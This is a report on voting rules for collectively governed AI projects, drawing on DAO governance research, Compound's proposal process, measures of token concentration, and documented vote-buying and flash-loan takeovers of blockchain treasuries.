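# Voting Rules for Collectively Governed AI Projects: Token, Reputation and Equal-Vote Designs

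## What the group decides and how a vote takes effect

A collectively governed AI project is one whose members, rather than a company's managers, decide how to build and use an AI system. The members may be funders, programmers, data suppliers, users or a mixture of these. They need rules for who may vote, how much each vote counts and what happens after the count. Most practical experience with such rules comes from online organisations that run lending services, exchanges and shared funds on a blockchain. Several AI projects have adopted these organisations' tools.

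### The parts of a DAO

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers keep in parallel. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on its current state, so no operator can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, pay it out and change its own settings under conditions set in its code. People use both through a wallet, which is software or a small device that stores an account's secret key and uses it to sign instructions.

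Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between the two technologies, identify two features of blockchains that are important for voting. Payments are irreversible, which makes a bad spending vote costly. Anyone can also open an account without registering, so one actor can pose as many members by opening many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

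A governance token is a tradable digital unit that carries voting rights. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is an organisation whose members decide by votes that are recorded on a blockchain and partly carried out by programs on it, called smart contracts. Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands let a DAO register as a legal entity, but Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that there is no widely accepted legal definition. They identify a DAO by its governance contract, the smart contract that sets who may decide and how. Under such a contract, token holders vote on decisions themselves instead of hiring managers to make them, and they can also amend the contract.

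Few DAOs are controlled by votes alone. Many also use a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key-holders sign, such as five out of seven. A timelock delays the execution of an approved vote so that members can inspect the change and leave if they dislike it. An admin key is a credential that can change or override the system without a vote. The lending service Compound had one when it introduced voting in 2020. Auditors at OpenZeppelin (2020) described a "guardian" account that could cancel any proposal not yet executed, and could also bypass the vote and appoint a new administrator for the timelock.

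The first attempt at the form was The DAO, which started on Ethereum in 2016 and was intended as an investment fund without managers. People bought tokens that would let them vote on which ventures to finance. An attacker used a flaw in its code to drain a large part of the money, so The DAO "never actually operated as intended" (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*). The code's results were final only if the people running Ethereum's computers left them alone, and most of these people switched to an altered version of the ledger that gave the money back. A minority objected and carried on with the old one.

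### The life of a proposal

Compound is a useful example of how a vote takes effect because other projects copied its voting system. Fritsch and colleagues call the system a role model and note that Uniswap, a large exchange, adapted its contracts. Compound's governance token is COMP, with a supply of 10 million.

A decision normally begins as plain text, and no program governs this early stage. On 19 September 2025 the risk-management firm Gauntlet posted a plan on Compound's forum to close down V2, an older version of the lending service. An advisory vote followed from 29 September to 6 October on Snapshot, a website where members vote without paying transaction fees. DefiLlama's *Compound*, a list of such votes, records 347,291 votes, all in favour. Compound (2025) proposed to members that the binding vote start on 10 October and execution follow on 20 October. The proposal did not pass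 until December, according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026), a disclosure filing on the project.

The binding stage runs through a smart contract called a governor. According to OpenZeppelin, members vote on a bundle of instructions to other smart contracts, together with a description that people can read. Compound's documentation sets out the steps. An account needs 25,000 votes, or 0.25% of all COMP, to submit a proposal. Some or all of these may be delegated by other holders, who hand over their voting weight until they withdraw it. A two-day review period follows. When it ends, the governor records every account's voting weight, so tokens bought later do not count. Voting then lasts three days. The proposal passes if more votes are for than against and at least 400,000 are in favour. The second condition is the quorum, the minimum participation or support needed for a vote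 to count.

After that, any account may place the proposal in the timelock, and after two days any account may trigger it. The governor then issues the instructions that change the settings or move the money, and no employee has to agree. The proposer can withdraw the proposal until it is triggered.

The documentation puts the whole cycle at a week or more, which is slightly out of date. Here is the rule next to the timestamps of Compound's *Establishment of Treasury Management Program and Treasury Management Committee* (2026), which passed with 1.88 million votes in favour and none against:

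| Stage | Period in the documentation | Treasury proposal, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 2 days | 44 hours |
| Voting | 3 days | 66 hours |
| Placing in the timelock | no fixed period | 4 minutes |
| Timelock | 2 days | 48 hours |
| Whole cycle | at least 7 days | 6.6 days |

An earlier vote seems to explain the gap. Until 2021, voting opened almost as soon as someone submitted a proposal. Compound's *Governance Analysis Period* (2021) introduced the two-day review to give developers time to look for errors and holders time to move their tokens or delegations. It set both periods in blocks, the batches in which a blockchain processes transactions: 13,140 for review and 19,710 for voting. Ethereum now produces a block about every 12 seconds, a little faster than in 2021, so the two periods last 43.8 and 65.7 hours. Another Compound proposal on the voting site Tally, from April 2026,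 also took 6.6 days.

### Votes that a program carries out and votes that ask people to act

A program carried out the entire treasury proposal, which transferred control of roughly 58 million dollars in reserves and investment accounts. Only part of the plan to close V2 could be carried out this way. The governor can stop new loans and divert all interest to the reserves by changing settings inside smart contracts, but someone with access to the website had to add the banner warning users.

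Some votes are only requests. In early 2026 gauntletgov.eth (2026), in *[Temperature Check] Compound Blue Deprecation*, asked holders to approve, in an "advisory/non-binding" vote, the end of a pilot service, with a banner, four weeks' notice and the closure of a web page. Members of ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum accounts, vote on proposals they label "social". One, by governance.kpk.eth, in *[EP 6.46] [Social] 2026 Endowment Investment Policy Update*, sets the policy that the manager of the ENS endowment is to follow. If the manager strayed from it, nothing would happen automatically. The members would have to notice and then use some other power, such as taking the money away.

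A governor program can change only what is held on the blockchain. Compound's token holders can change an interest rate in under a week, but they do not own the trademarks or the software's copyright, which belongs to the company Compound Labs. Blockworks reports that the handover of the web domain and social media accounts from Compound Labs to a foundation had run into unresolved legal questions by the end of 2025.

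AI models mostly run outside the blockchain. Every computer on a blockchain repeats every calculation, so running a large model there, let alone training one, would be prohibitively expensive. Allen and colleagues write that votes on a blockchain directly change code, but that for AI models hosted elsewhere "this link is broken". A governor can still pay for training or refuse to, but it cannot do the training itself.

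### What an AI project has to decide

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, often many billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and use a model, chiefly specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights by working through large amounts of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts how an existing model behaves. Deployment means putting a model to use, commonly through a hosted service, where users send requests and the weights stay on the operator's machines.

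The decisions that come up in such a project differ in how easily the group can take them back.

| Decision | A typical question | Can the group reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much to spend on compute, staff and audits? | In part. It can stop future payments, but a completed blockchain payment is final. |
| Data | Which texts, images or records should the model learn from? | In part. The next run can leave data out, but a finished model keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. |
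| Training goals | Which behaviour to reward, which requests to refuse? | Yes, at a price. The project can fine-tune again or go back to saved weights. |
| Safety tests | Which tests to run, and which results block a release? | Yes, until a release has relied on them. |
| Release | A hosted service, or weights for anyone to download? | A hosted service, yes. Published weights, no. |
| Access | Who may use the model, for what and at what price? | Yes, for future use. |
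| Pausing | Whether to halt a training run or a service? | Yes. |
| Changes to the rules | Who votes, with what weight, by what majority? | Only if the new rules leave the group able to vote them out again. |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that cannot be reversed. Once strangers have downloaded them, a later vote can only change what the project does with its own copy. A paused service, by contrast, can be restarted. Compound uses this difference by letting a multisig switch off certain functions without a vote, but not switch them back on. The April 2026 proposal mentioned above, which lifted a pause in some of Compound's lending markets, had to go through the full cycle.

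Changes to the rules deserve more suspicion than the other rows in the table, even though they look harmless. ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) replaced the governor through a vote held under the old one. The holders can now change the quorum and set the review period, the voting period and the number of votes needed to submit a proposal to any value. This lets them correct a bad setting, but one successful vote could also eliminate the review period, or raise the number of votes needed to submit a proposal so high that only the winners of that vote could ever submit another.

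Not every technical choice is suited to a vote. Allen and colleagues sort the decisions made in developing a model by how much a community could usefully contribute. They see little hope of meaningful input on the enormous datasets used in the first stage of training, and more on the smaller ones used in fine-tuning. They would leave the number of layers in a network to engineers, but they think a wide range of people should have a say in the model's values and biases. Safety tests are harder to classify because how much risk is acceptable before release is partly a question of values, but judging whether a test measures that risk requires technical knowledge.

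Existing projects have barely begun on the harder items. Allen and colleagues mention two blockchain companies, Modulus Labs and Giza, that are exploring DAO structures for networks that run AI models and prove the results correct. Governance there covers the network's settings but not the models.

### When a vote amounts to control

In this report, a group has meaningful control when its decision changes what happens to the AI system, it can stop what it opposes, and nobody else can override it. A group can lack this control even if it holds regular, honest votes on every item in the table.

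Each condition can fail on its own. Members might vote for stricter training goals and the engineers might go on as before, so the decision changes nothing. Members might have a real say over every proposal put to them, while the company that runs the servers can release a new version without asking them, so they can approve proposals but cannot stop a release. Or a vote might take effect and block what it should until somebody uses an admin key or starts another copy of the weights.

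Compound does well on the first two conditions for its lending contracts, but the third is less clear-cut. Its community multisig, which serves as proposal guardian, may cancel proposals that it considers malicious or technically unsound. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended this power from September 2026 to February 2030. The holders granted the power by vote, and it expires on a fixed date. But removing the guardian early would require a proposal, which the guardian could apparently cancel too. This arrangement is probably sensible for a lending service at risk of theft, but an auditor should still record it as an override.

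### The example project

Later calculations use an invented AI project with 1,000 members and 1,000,000 governance tokens, each worth 10 dollars. For simplicity, every member is one person with one account. Ten investors hold 62,500 tokens each, 90 contributors hold 2,500 each, and 900 users hold 100 each. The project's treasury holds the remaining 60,000 tokens, which are not used to vote.

| Group | Members | Tokens per member | Tokens in all | Share of votes by token | Share of votes by equal vote |
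|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10 | 62,500 | 625,000 | 66.5% | 1% |
| Contributors | 90 | 2,500 | 225,000 | 23.9% | 9% |
| Users | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 9.6% | 90% |
| Treasury | none | none | 60,000 | no vote | no vote |

The token percentages are shares of the 940,000 tokens that can vote, so the investors' share is 625,000 divided by 940,000. Under token voting, one investor has as many votes as 625 users. Under an equal vote, each person has one vote, so the users can outvote everyone else nine to one.

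Leaving out the treasury follows the practice of companies, which do not vote the shares they hold in themselves. If treasury tokens could be used to vote, whoever controlled the treasury's wallet could use the group's own property to sway its decisions. Pahari and colleagues argue that DAOs should apply the same principle, and they found that one of the 48 DAOs in their sample had let treasury tokens register to vote. A treasury of six percent is modest compared with that sample, in which 28 DAOs kept back at least a tenth of their tokens.

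## Voting by token

Under token voting, a member's voting weight is their share of the governance tokens that can vote. If *n* members hold tokens and member *i* holds *t* of them, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{t_i}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}$$

Each investor in the example project has 62,500 / 940,000, or 6.65%, of the votes. Some DAOs count only the tokens that holders have registered or locked, and *t* then stands for only those tokens.

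### The case for counting tokens

The rule works without anybody knowing who the members are. An investor who splits 62,500 tokens across a hundred accounts still has a combined voting weight of 6.65%, so a Sybil attack gains nothing. This is probably a large part of why token voting became the default on blockchains.

The other argument, made by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) in *Slaying the Dragon*, is that a DAO's voters own its tokens, so a bad decision costs them money directly. In a company, by contrast, managers decide and shareholders bear much of the result. One of their examples is MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency backed by borrowers' collateral. Its token holders vote on which collateral to accept, and their tokens lose value if they choose badly. Voting by token also gives the most votes to those with the most to lose. In the example project, a user has 1,000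 dollars at stake and an investor has 625,000, so the investor has much more reason to read the proposals.

The drawback of voting by token is that a few people can control decisions. Eight of the ten investors hold 500,000 tokens, and the other 992 members hold 440,000 between them. Those eight can pass anything that needs a simple majority, even if every other member votes against it. Most members usually don't vote. If all ten investors vote and only a tenth of the other tokens are used, the investors cast 625,000 of 656,500 votes, or 95%, and six of them are enough for a majority.

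### Measuring concentration

Researchers mostly describe this kind of imbalance with two numbers. The Gini coefficient takes every pair of members, averages the difference in their voting weights and divides by twice the average weight:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2n}$$

It is 0 when every member has the same weight and approaches 1 when one member out of very many has all the weight. The example project scores 0.86.

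The smallest majority coalition, often called the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of members who together hold more than half of the votes. In the example project it is eight. An auditor is likely to ask for this number first, but it depends on the threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, the ten investors would fall just short and need one contributor to join them. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the number also does not show how votes are distributed outside the coalition.

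The Gini coefficient can be even more misleading. If all 900 users dropped out of the count, it would fall from 0.86 to 0.64, suggesting greater equality. Yet the investors' share of the votes would rise from 66.5% to 73.5%, and the smallest majority coalition would shrink from eight to seven. If only two people held tokens, with half each, the coefficient would be zero, which indicates perfect equality.

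Both measures also count each account as a separate person. If every investor split their tokens equally across ten accounts, a majority would seem to need 76 accounts, although the same eight people would still control them.

Fritsch and colleagues compared token Ginis with those of household wealth, which they put at 0.85 for the United States. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises such comparisons because governance tokens serve a different purpose from household savings. It recommends adding the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares and ranges from almost 0 to 1. The example project scores 0.045. These numbers don't show who may submit proposals or who holds an admin key, and *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) advises treating them only as signals.

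### Forty-eight DAOs in September 2025

Pahari and colleagues conducted the broadest study of how DAO rules produce concentration. They chose DAOs with the largest treasuries listed on the tracking site DeepDAO in May 2024. Each ran its governance contracts on Ethereum, let anyone join by acquiring tokens, and had held a vote in the previous six months. The researchers read each project's documentation and smart contracts to learn who could vote and how. They then used their own copy of the Ethereum ledger to record who held the tokens on 1 September 2025.

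The researchers started with all issued tokens and subtracted those in the treasury and those that are unvested, meaning promised to staff or investors but not yet available to them. The remaining tokens, called outstanding tokens, should be usable for voting. They looked for treasury and unvested tokens mainly among each DAO's 50 largest holders, so they probably missed some.

In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders have more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register before voting. Holders in those DAOs have registered an average of 21% of outstanding tokens, according to the paper. They have registered more than half in only four.

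The 21% is the average of the percentages in the paper's table, which give registered tokens as a share of all issued tokens. Measured against outstanding tokens, the same data give about 28%. Three unusual DAOs raise the average. Nouns and DXdao register holders automatically, and Nexus Mutual requires people to prove their identity before they can hold tokens. In the median DAO, holders have registered only about 15% of issued tokens.

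The total supply of tokens can change too. Nineteen of the 48 DAOs don't cap how many new ones can be created. If the example project's rules let a majority issue a million tokens to the investors, everyone else's share of the votes would drop from 33.5% to 16.2%, even if nobody sold any tokens.

### How registration shrinks the electorate

In most of these DAOs, token holders cannot vote until they register their tokens by sending an instruction from the wallet that holds them. In Compound and Uniswap, the instruction names a delegate, who may be the holder. Registration is sensible because it prevents voting by treasury contracts that cannot send the instruction. It does not always exclude unvested tokens, which Pahari and colleagues found registered in five DAOs.

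The registration requirement also keeps out many legitimate holders. People who buy tokens on an exchange such as Binance or Coinbase often leave them there, in wallets that the exchange controls. Others deposit tokens in lending programs or automated exchanges to earn a return, and many of these have no way to register. On average, conventional exchanges hold over 10% of outstanding tokens, and lending programs and automated exchanges hold another 3.5%. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, these exchanges and lending programs hold more tokens than are registered to vote.

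Suppose the 900 users in the example project all keep their tokens on one exchange. The exchange's wallet would contain 90,000 tokens, more than any investor has. If the exchange doesn't vote, the users lose their 9.6% of the vote. If it votes with their tokens, it becomes the largest voter in the project.

Something like the second case happened in October 2022, when Binance registered tokens on Uniswap. After a public outcry, it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. At Lido, which does not require registration, Binance has the largest holding, and Pahari and colleagues conclude that it could guarantee the outcome of votes. According to the research that Balietti and colleagues review, exchanges had never used this power, but a project that relies on their restraint has no rule to stop them from using it.

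It isn't clear who owns the tokens that customers keep with a crypto company. A stockbroker's customers own the shares in their accounts, but when the crypto companies Celsius and FTX went bankrupt, their customers were treated as creditors, as if they had lent the companies their tokens.

Identity checks can separate real members from treasury accounts more reliably, but they put people off. Goldfinch, a lending project, lets anyone hold its tokens but requires an identity check to vote. Holders have registered 0.43% of the tokens.

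### Locking tokens to vote

Staking here means locking tokens in a smart contract in return for votes. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs require it for registration. The main aim is to stop someone from buying tokens for a single vote and selling them straight afterwards. None of the DAOs in the study that use staking has suffered such an attack.

Token voting has two versions. In six DAOs, votes depend only on the number of tokens, and a holder who wants them back must wait a week or two, during which the tokens carry no votes. In nine others, votes also depend on how long the tokens will stay locked, an arrangement known as vote escrow. The exchange Curve pioneered it, with a maximum lock of four years. Votes are roughly proportional to the time remaining. For example, 1,000 tokens locked for four years give 1,000 votes, which fall to 500 after two years unless the holder extends the lock.

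Curve pays holders who lock their tokens a share of its income, and the longest locks, which last four years, earn the most. Few people want to give up access to their money for that long, so companies and programs such as Convex have made a business of locking tokens for them. Convex locks a holder's tokens for the maximum period, keeps renewing the lock, and gets the votes. In return, the holder gets a substitute token that pays the income minus a fee and can be sold at any time.

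The rule was meant to give votes to the most committed members, but it has given many of them to firms that hold other people's tokens. Convex has 53% of the votes at Curve, StakeDAO has 57% at Angle, and Aura has 65% at Balancer, so a single firm holds a majority in each of these three DAOs. Convex also has 46% at Frax. Holders can always leave by selling their substitute tokens, often at a large discount, but they cannot get the original tokens back from the intermediary.

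### Why delegation gathers votes

Delegation is supposed to help members who lack the time to vote. It can also spread power, for instance when an inactive investor delegates votes to several active members. But a wallet usually has to delegate its whole balance to a single other wallet, so an investor who wants several delegates must first divide the tokens among several wallets.

The websites where people choose a delegate add to the effect. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports that Tally ranks delegates by voting power by default. Newcomers who pick from the top of the list give the leaders more votes and make their position safer. This is plausible, although the evidence the paper cites comes from rankings elsewhere, such as Amazon's product listings. At ENS, the most popular delegate has votes from 6,614 accounts.

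Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates in each DAO with the ten largest voters before delegation. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the delegates' combined share was more than five percentage points higher. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made almost no difference. One reason may be that many delegations don't transfer votes to anyone else. Based on counts from Messias and Ide, 92% of delegations at Uniswap and 83% at Compound are from an account to itself, which only registers its own votes, compared with 29% at ENS.

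Pahari and colleagues propose partial delegation as a remedy. An exchange would register its wallet once and then pass votes to its customers in proportion to their tokens. In the example above, each user would get 100 of the exchange's 90,000 votes and could cast them or assign them to a delegate. Stockbrokers already offer some customers a similar service. The 0x project lets one wallet delegate to several others, and it is the only DAO in the sample where delegation made voting power less concentrated.

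Partial delegation would give many people a vote they should already have had, but it has limits. Based on the study's averages, exchanges, lending programs and similar holders have perhaps a fifth of the unregistered tokens, although the study's list of exchanges is incomplete. Exchanges would also have to report honestly who owns the tokens they hold. In the example project, the investors would keep their majority because partial delegation doesn't change who owns the tokens.

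### What the other measurements count

Two more studies help show whether the 48 DAOs are typical. Messias and Ide measured five large DAOs in June 2025, three of which Fritsch and colleagues had examined in March 2022. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) looks at the votes people cast. Balietti and colleagues report that it covers 342 DAOs and singles out "blockvoters", who cast over 5% of the votes on a proposal.

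| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pahari and colleagues, 48 DAOs, 2025 | Voting power of the ten largest holders | Over half in 39 DAOs |
| Fritsch and colleagues, 2022 | Delegates needed for a majority of delegated tokens | Compound 8, Uniswap 11, ENS 18 |
| Messias and Ide, 2025 | Delegates needed for a majority of delegated tokens | Compound 13, Uniswap 16, ENS 1 |
| Messias and Ide, 2025 | Gini coefficient of tokens held | Above 0.99 at Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap; 0.75 at Nouns |
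| Cong and colleagues, 342 DAOs | Share of votes that blockvoters cast | 76.2% |

At Compound and Uniswap, the smallest group of delegates that could form a majority grew by five in three years, while the Gini coefficient of delegated votes stayed at about 0.99. The coefficient is nearly useless for tracking change at this level because thousands of tiny accounts dominate it.

The single ENS delegate may be an account set up for vetoes rather than a dominant member. ENS is the one DAO mentioned earlier whose treasury tokens were registered to vote, and the forum post that Pahari and colleagues cite for this introduces such an account. If so, the figure reflects a safety mechanism, though someone must still control the account.

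Messias and Ide also report a very low Gini coefficient, 0.08, for the number of accounts behind each Uniswap delegate. They take this as a sign of broad support, but self-delegation is a more likely explanation. If most delegates have only themselves as supporters, the counts will be nearly equal. When they left out delegates with a single supporter, the coefficient rose to 0.71.

Turnout matters as much as ownership. Turnout averaged about 6.3% in the 342 DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% at conventional companies. All ten investors in the example project would count as blockvoters, even at full turnout.

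None of this shows that large holders override the rest. Fritsch and colleagues compared the largest delegates, who together held 90% of the votes, with everyone else. The two groups wanted different results on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. These figures could understate disagreement, because people may not bother to submit proposals that the large delegates would reject, and small voters can see how the large ones voted before voting themselves.

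### When a large holder gains from harming the rest

A large holder loses money when the token's price falls, so it isn't obvious why small holders should worry about one. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, by Han and co-authors, uses a mathematical model to work out when they should.

In the model, one large holder, the "whale", starts with a fraction *y* of the tokens. Many small holders own the rest, and none can affect the result alone. Someone puts forward a proposal that would cut the value of every token by a fraction θ but bring the whale a private benefit *B*. The small holders all vote against it. The whale can buy the tokens it lacks for a majority, but large purchases drive up the price, and trading costs rise with the square of the amount bought. Later it must sell everything by a fixed date, which is also costly. If *P* is the value of all the tokens without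 the proposal and *K* the additional cost of trading, the whale passes the proposal when

$$B > \theta P y + K$$

The term θ*Py* is the whale's loss on the tokens it already owns. A bigger holding increases this loss but lowers *K*, since the whale has fewer votes left to buy. If the tokens are hard enough to trade, the danger is therefore greatest when the whale's holding is mid-sized, because it is close to a majority but most of the damage still falls on others.

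Suppose eight investors in the example project also own a company that rents chips to it. They hold a majority of the votes, so they can approve an overpriced contract with their company without buying any votes. The contract cuts the token's price from 10 dollars to 8. The investors lose a million dollars on their tokens, but they still come out ahead if the contract brings them more than that. The other members lose 880,000 dollars and get nothing from the contract.

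To test the model, Han and co-authors collected votes from 570 DAOs on Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. They calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of the votes cast each week and compared it with the next week's growth, measured by customers' deposits or by the number of users. The index averaged 0.32, seven times that of the example project, and the three largest voters cast an average of 68% of the votes.

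DAOs with more concentrated voting grew more slowly. In the paper's estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in the concentration index, starting from zero, is associated with 3.9 percentage points less weekly deposit growth. At average concentration, the difference is about two points, which is still large for one week. The relationship reversed above an index of 0.67, which fits the prediction that a holder with nearly all the tokens has less to gain from doing damage.

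Slow growth could also cause concentration, if small holders leave a failing project first. To address this, the study looked at 138 DAOs that gave away tokens, after which voting became less concentrated. The results were similar when it used only the part of concentration that these giveaways and a few other variables predicted. This partly addresses the problem, but projects choose when to give tokens away and may do so when they expect to grow. The study also finds only the slower growth that harmful proposals would cause, without identifying the proposals themselves.

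Three conditions reduce the conflict, in the model and mostly in the data. Concentration does less damage in large, valuable services, where the whale has more to lose. Tokens that are hard to trade offer some protection because buying the missing votes costs more, but only while the three largest voters have less than half of the votes. Lock-in periods make it harder for the whale to cash out before the damage shows in the price. DAOs with staking had weekly deposit growth 5.6 to 7.2 points higher than those without it. Locking tokens can count as a deposit, so the difference in user growth, 3.5 to 5.7 points, is probably the better measure.

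The finding on lock-in is hard to reconcile with what happened at Curve. In the model, the whale locks its own tokens and loses money if their price falls. At Curve, Convex votes with locked tokens that its customers paid for, and those customers hold substitutes they can sell immediately. The voter who controls the result is therefore not the one whose money is at risk.

### Harm to people who hold no tokens

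The argument from financial stake depends on voters being the people harmed by mistakes. This is roughly true of a lending service, although its customers may also lose money. But an AI system can harm people who have never heard of the project, for instance when criminals use it for fraud. In the model of Han and co-authors, θ is the fall in value for token holders, and no term in the inequality represents harm to anyone else.

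Suppose the example project can skip two months of safety tests and release a model early. This would add one dollar to the value of each of its million tokens, before any compensation it might have to pay. The expected harm to outsiders is 5 million dollars. Every member, from the largest investor to the smallest user, gains from voting yes. The proposal would therefore pass without a whale's support, and spreading the tokens evenly would not change the outcome.

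Defenders of token voting can reply that harm to outsiders also costs the holders money through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, which is sometimes true. If the project expected to pay for a fifth of the harm, or 1 million dollars, the early release would bring the holders no net gain, so their financial stake would give them no reason to vote for it.

The reply fails for the worst harms because holders can lose no more than their tokens are worth, assuming that courts do not pursue them personally. The project's tokens are worth $10 million in total. Suppose the early release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, which is an expected loss to outsiders of $10 million. Even if the law made the project pay for all the damage, the holders' own expected loss would be only $100,000, a 1% chance of losing their $10 million. They stand to gain $1 million, so on financial grounds they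 should vote yes. Holders who can sell before the harm is discovered have even less reason to vote no. A four-year lock would help with damage that appears within four years, provided that no intermediary lets holders cash out early.

Members may vote against a profitable release because they think it is wrong, but token voting gives the most weight to those who stand to make the most money from it. If all 900 users in the example project voted against the release on principle, the investors could still pass it. Under an equal vote the users would win, though the people at risk of the fraud would still have no vote unless they were members.

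## Buying, borrowing and bribing votes

Anyone with enough money can buy control of a token-voting project by buying its governance tokens. Suppose members of the example project vote with 20% of the 940,000 tokens that can vote, or 188,000 tokens. An outsider who buys 188,001 tokens from members who don't vote will win even if all 188,000 of the other votes are no. At $10 a token, this costs about $1.9 million before the buying pushes up the price.

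Suppose also that the project spent 20 million dollars training its model, and that a vote can transfer the weights. The outsider then gets the model for less than a tenth of what it cost to train.

### What a majority costs

If *N* tokens can vote, members normally use a fraction *τ* of them, and the buyer pays an average price *p*, then beating a united opposition costs

$$C = p\,(\tau N + 1)$$

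The formula holds up to a turnout of about half. Beyond that, too few idle tokens remain, and the buyer has to buy some from people who would have voted no. Each of those purchases adds a yes vote and removes a no vote, so the buyer never needs more than 470,001 tokens, a bare majority of the total.

| Turnout | Tokens needed | Cost at 10 dollars each | Cost if the price climbs steadily from 10 to 50 dollars |
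|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,001 | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 20% | 188,001 | $1.9 million | $5.6 million |
| 50% or more | 470,001 | $4.7 million | $14.1 million |

A turnout of 5% is plausible. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), looked at the last five votes in each of 26 DAOs and found that holders voted with an average of 5% of all tokens.

Rising prices offer limited protection. At 20% turnout, the average price would have to reach 106 dollars per token before the votes cost as much as the training run. The buyer can also sell the tokens afterwards. A buyer who pays an average of 15 dollars per token and gets back 5 loses 1.9 million dollars, the same amount as in the simple calculation.

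A shortage of tokens for sale is a bigger obstacle. Feichtinger and colleagues measured how many tokens a buyer could get on the exchange Uniswap in March 2024. The supply was large enough to submit a proposal in 17 of the 26 DAOs, but it exceeded the average number of votes cast in only two. These are minimum figures because they leave out conventional exchanges.

Existing members need to buy fewer tokens. If an investor in the example project is one of its usual voters, the others cast only 125,500 votes in total, and the investor can outvote them by buying 63,001 tokens for about 630,000 dollars.

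The comparison with 20 million dollars is odd because all the project's tokens together are worth only 10 million. Buyers might think the model is worth less than its training cost, or doubt that holders could ever sell it. But real DAOs have had similar gaps. DigixDAO's members voted to dissolve it and share out a treasury worth more than all its tokens. In March 2024, Ampleforth's treasury, excluding its own tokens, was worth five times as much as the tokens registered to vote.

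An attacker can also profit without taking the assets. Balietti and colleagues point out that a trader can bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a harmful proposal. A financial stake is supposed to make voters careful, but this one rewards the trader for doing damage.

### Four takeovers

Steem is a blockchain built for social media. Its token holders elect 20 "witnesses", who control the system. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a blockchain called Tron, acquired 30% of the tokens. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the witnesses froze his holding, each side tried to install its own candidates, and Sun eventually won control. The freeze overrode token voting, but it only delayed him. With enough tokens he could choose the people in charge, so he didn't need to exploit a flaw in the code.

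Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, lost its treasury on 17 April 2022. The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so the lender needs no collateral. A loan of about 1 billion dollars gave the attacker two thirds of the votes, and an emergency function let a majority of that size carry out a proposal at once. The proposal's text described a donation to Ukraine. The attack caused losses of about 182 million dollars, of which the attacker kept about 76 million. It took 13 seconds, according to Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) in *Perils of current DAO governance*. The attacker then passed the money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from, and the project never recovered it.

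At Build Finance, a much smaller project, the attacker needed two attempts. Members spotted the first proposal on 9 February 2022, warned each other in a chat room and voted it down. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again, and this time nobody noticed. The proposal passed and let the attacker create new tokens, which the attacker exchanged for about 470,000 dollars of other people's money on automated exchanges. Manzano Kharman and Smyth date the takeover to 2018, which must be a mistake because the project's announcement and the press reports that Feichtinger and colleagues cite are all from 2022.

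In Compound's Proposal 289, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked for 499,000 COMP from the treasury, worth about 24 million dollars, to invest for a year in a product of their own. Two earlier proposals had failed. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same team's study of concentration, traced 29 wallets that had bought about 564,000 COMP over four months, mostly through the exchanges KuCoin and ByBit, and had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. Members discussing the threat on the forum thought the group had about 325,000.

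Voting on a $24 million Compound Finance proposal opened on 25 July 2024. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had fewer than 120,000 votes in favour. About 564,000 more then arrived, and it passed by 682,191 to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. The security firm Sigma Prime counted votes from 57 addresses, out of about 290,000 that held COMP.

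The timing probably decided the outcome, because voting costs a fee and opponents who see a proposal losing have little reason to pay it. Three of the 48 DAOs in the study extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would likely have defeated Proposal 289.

Whether this was an attack is debatable. The buyers broke no rule, and they seemingly had good reason to protect COMP's value, since the tokens they had bought were worth about 27 million dollars at July's price, more than they were asking for. But they could sell later, and Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* mentions estimates that the 499,000 COMP would have given Humpy enough tokens to influence future votes.

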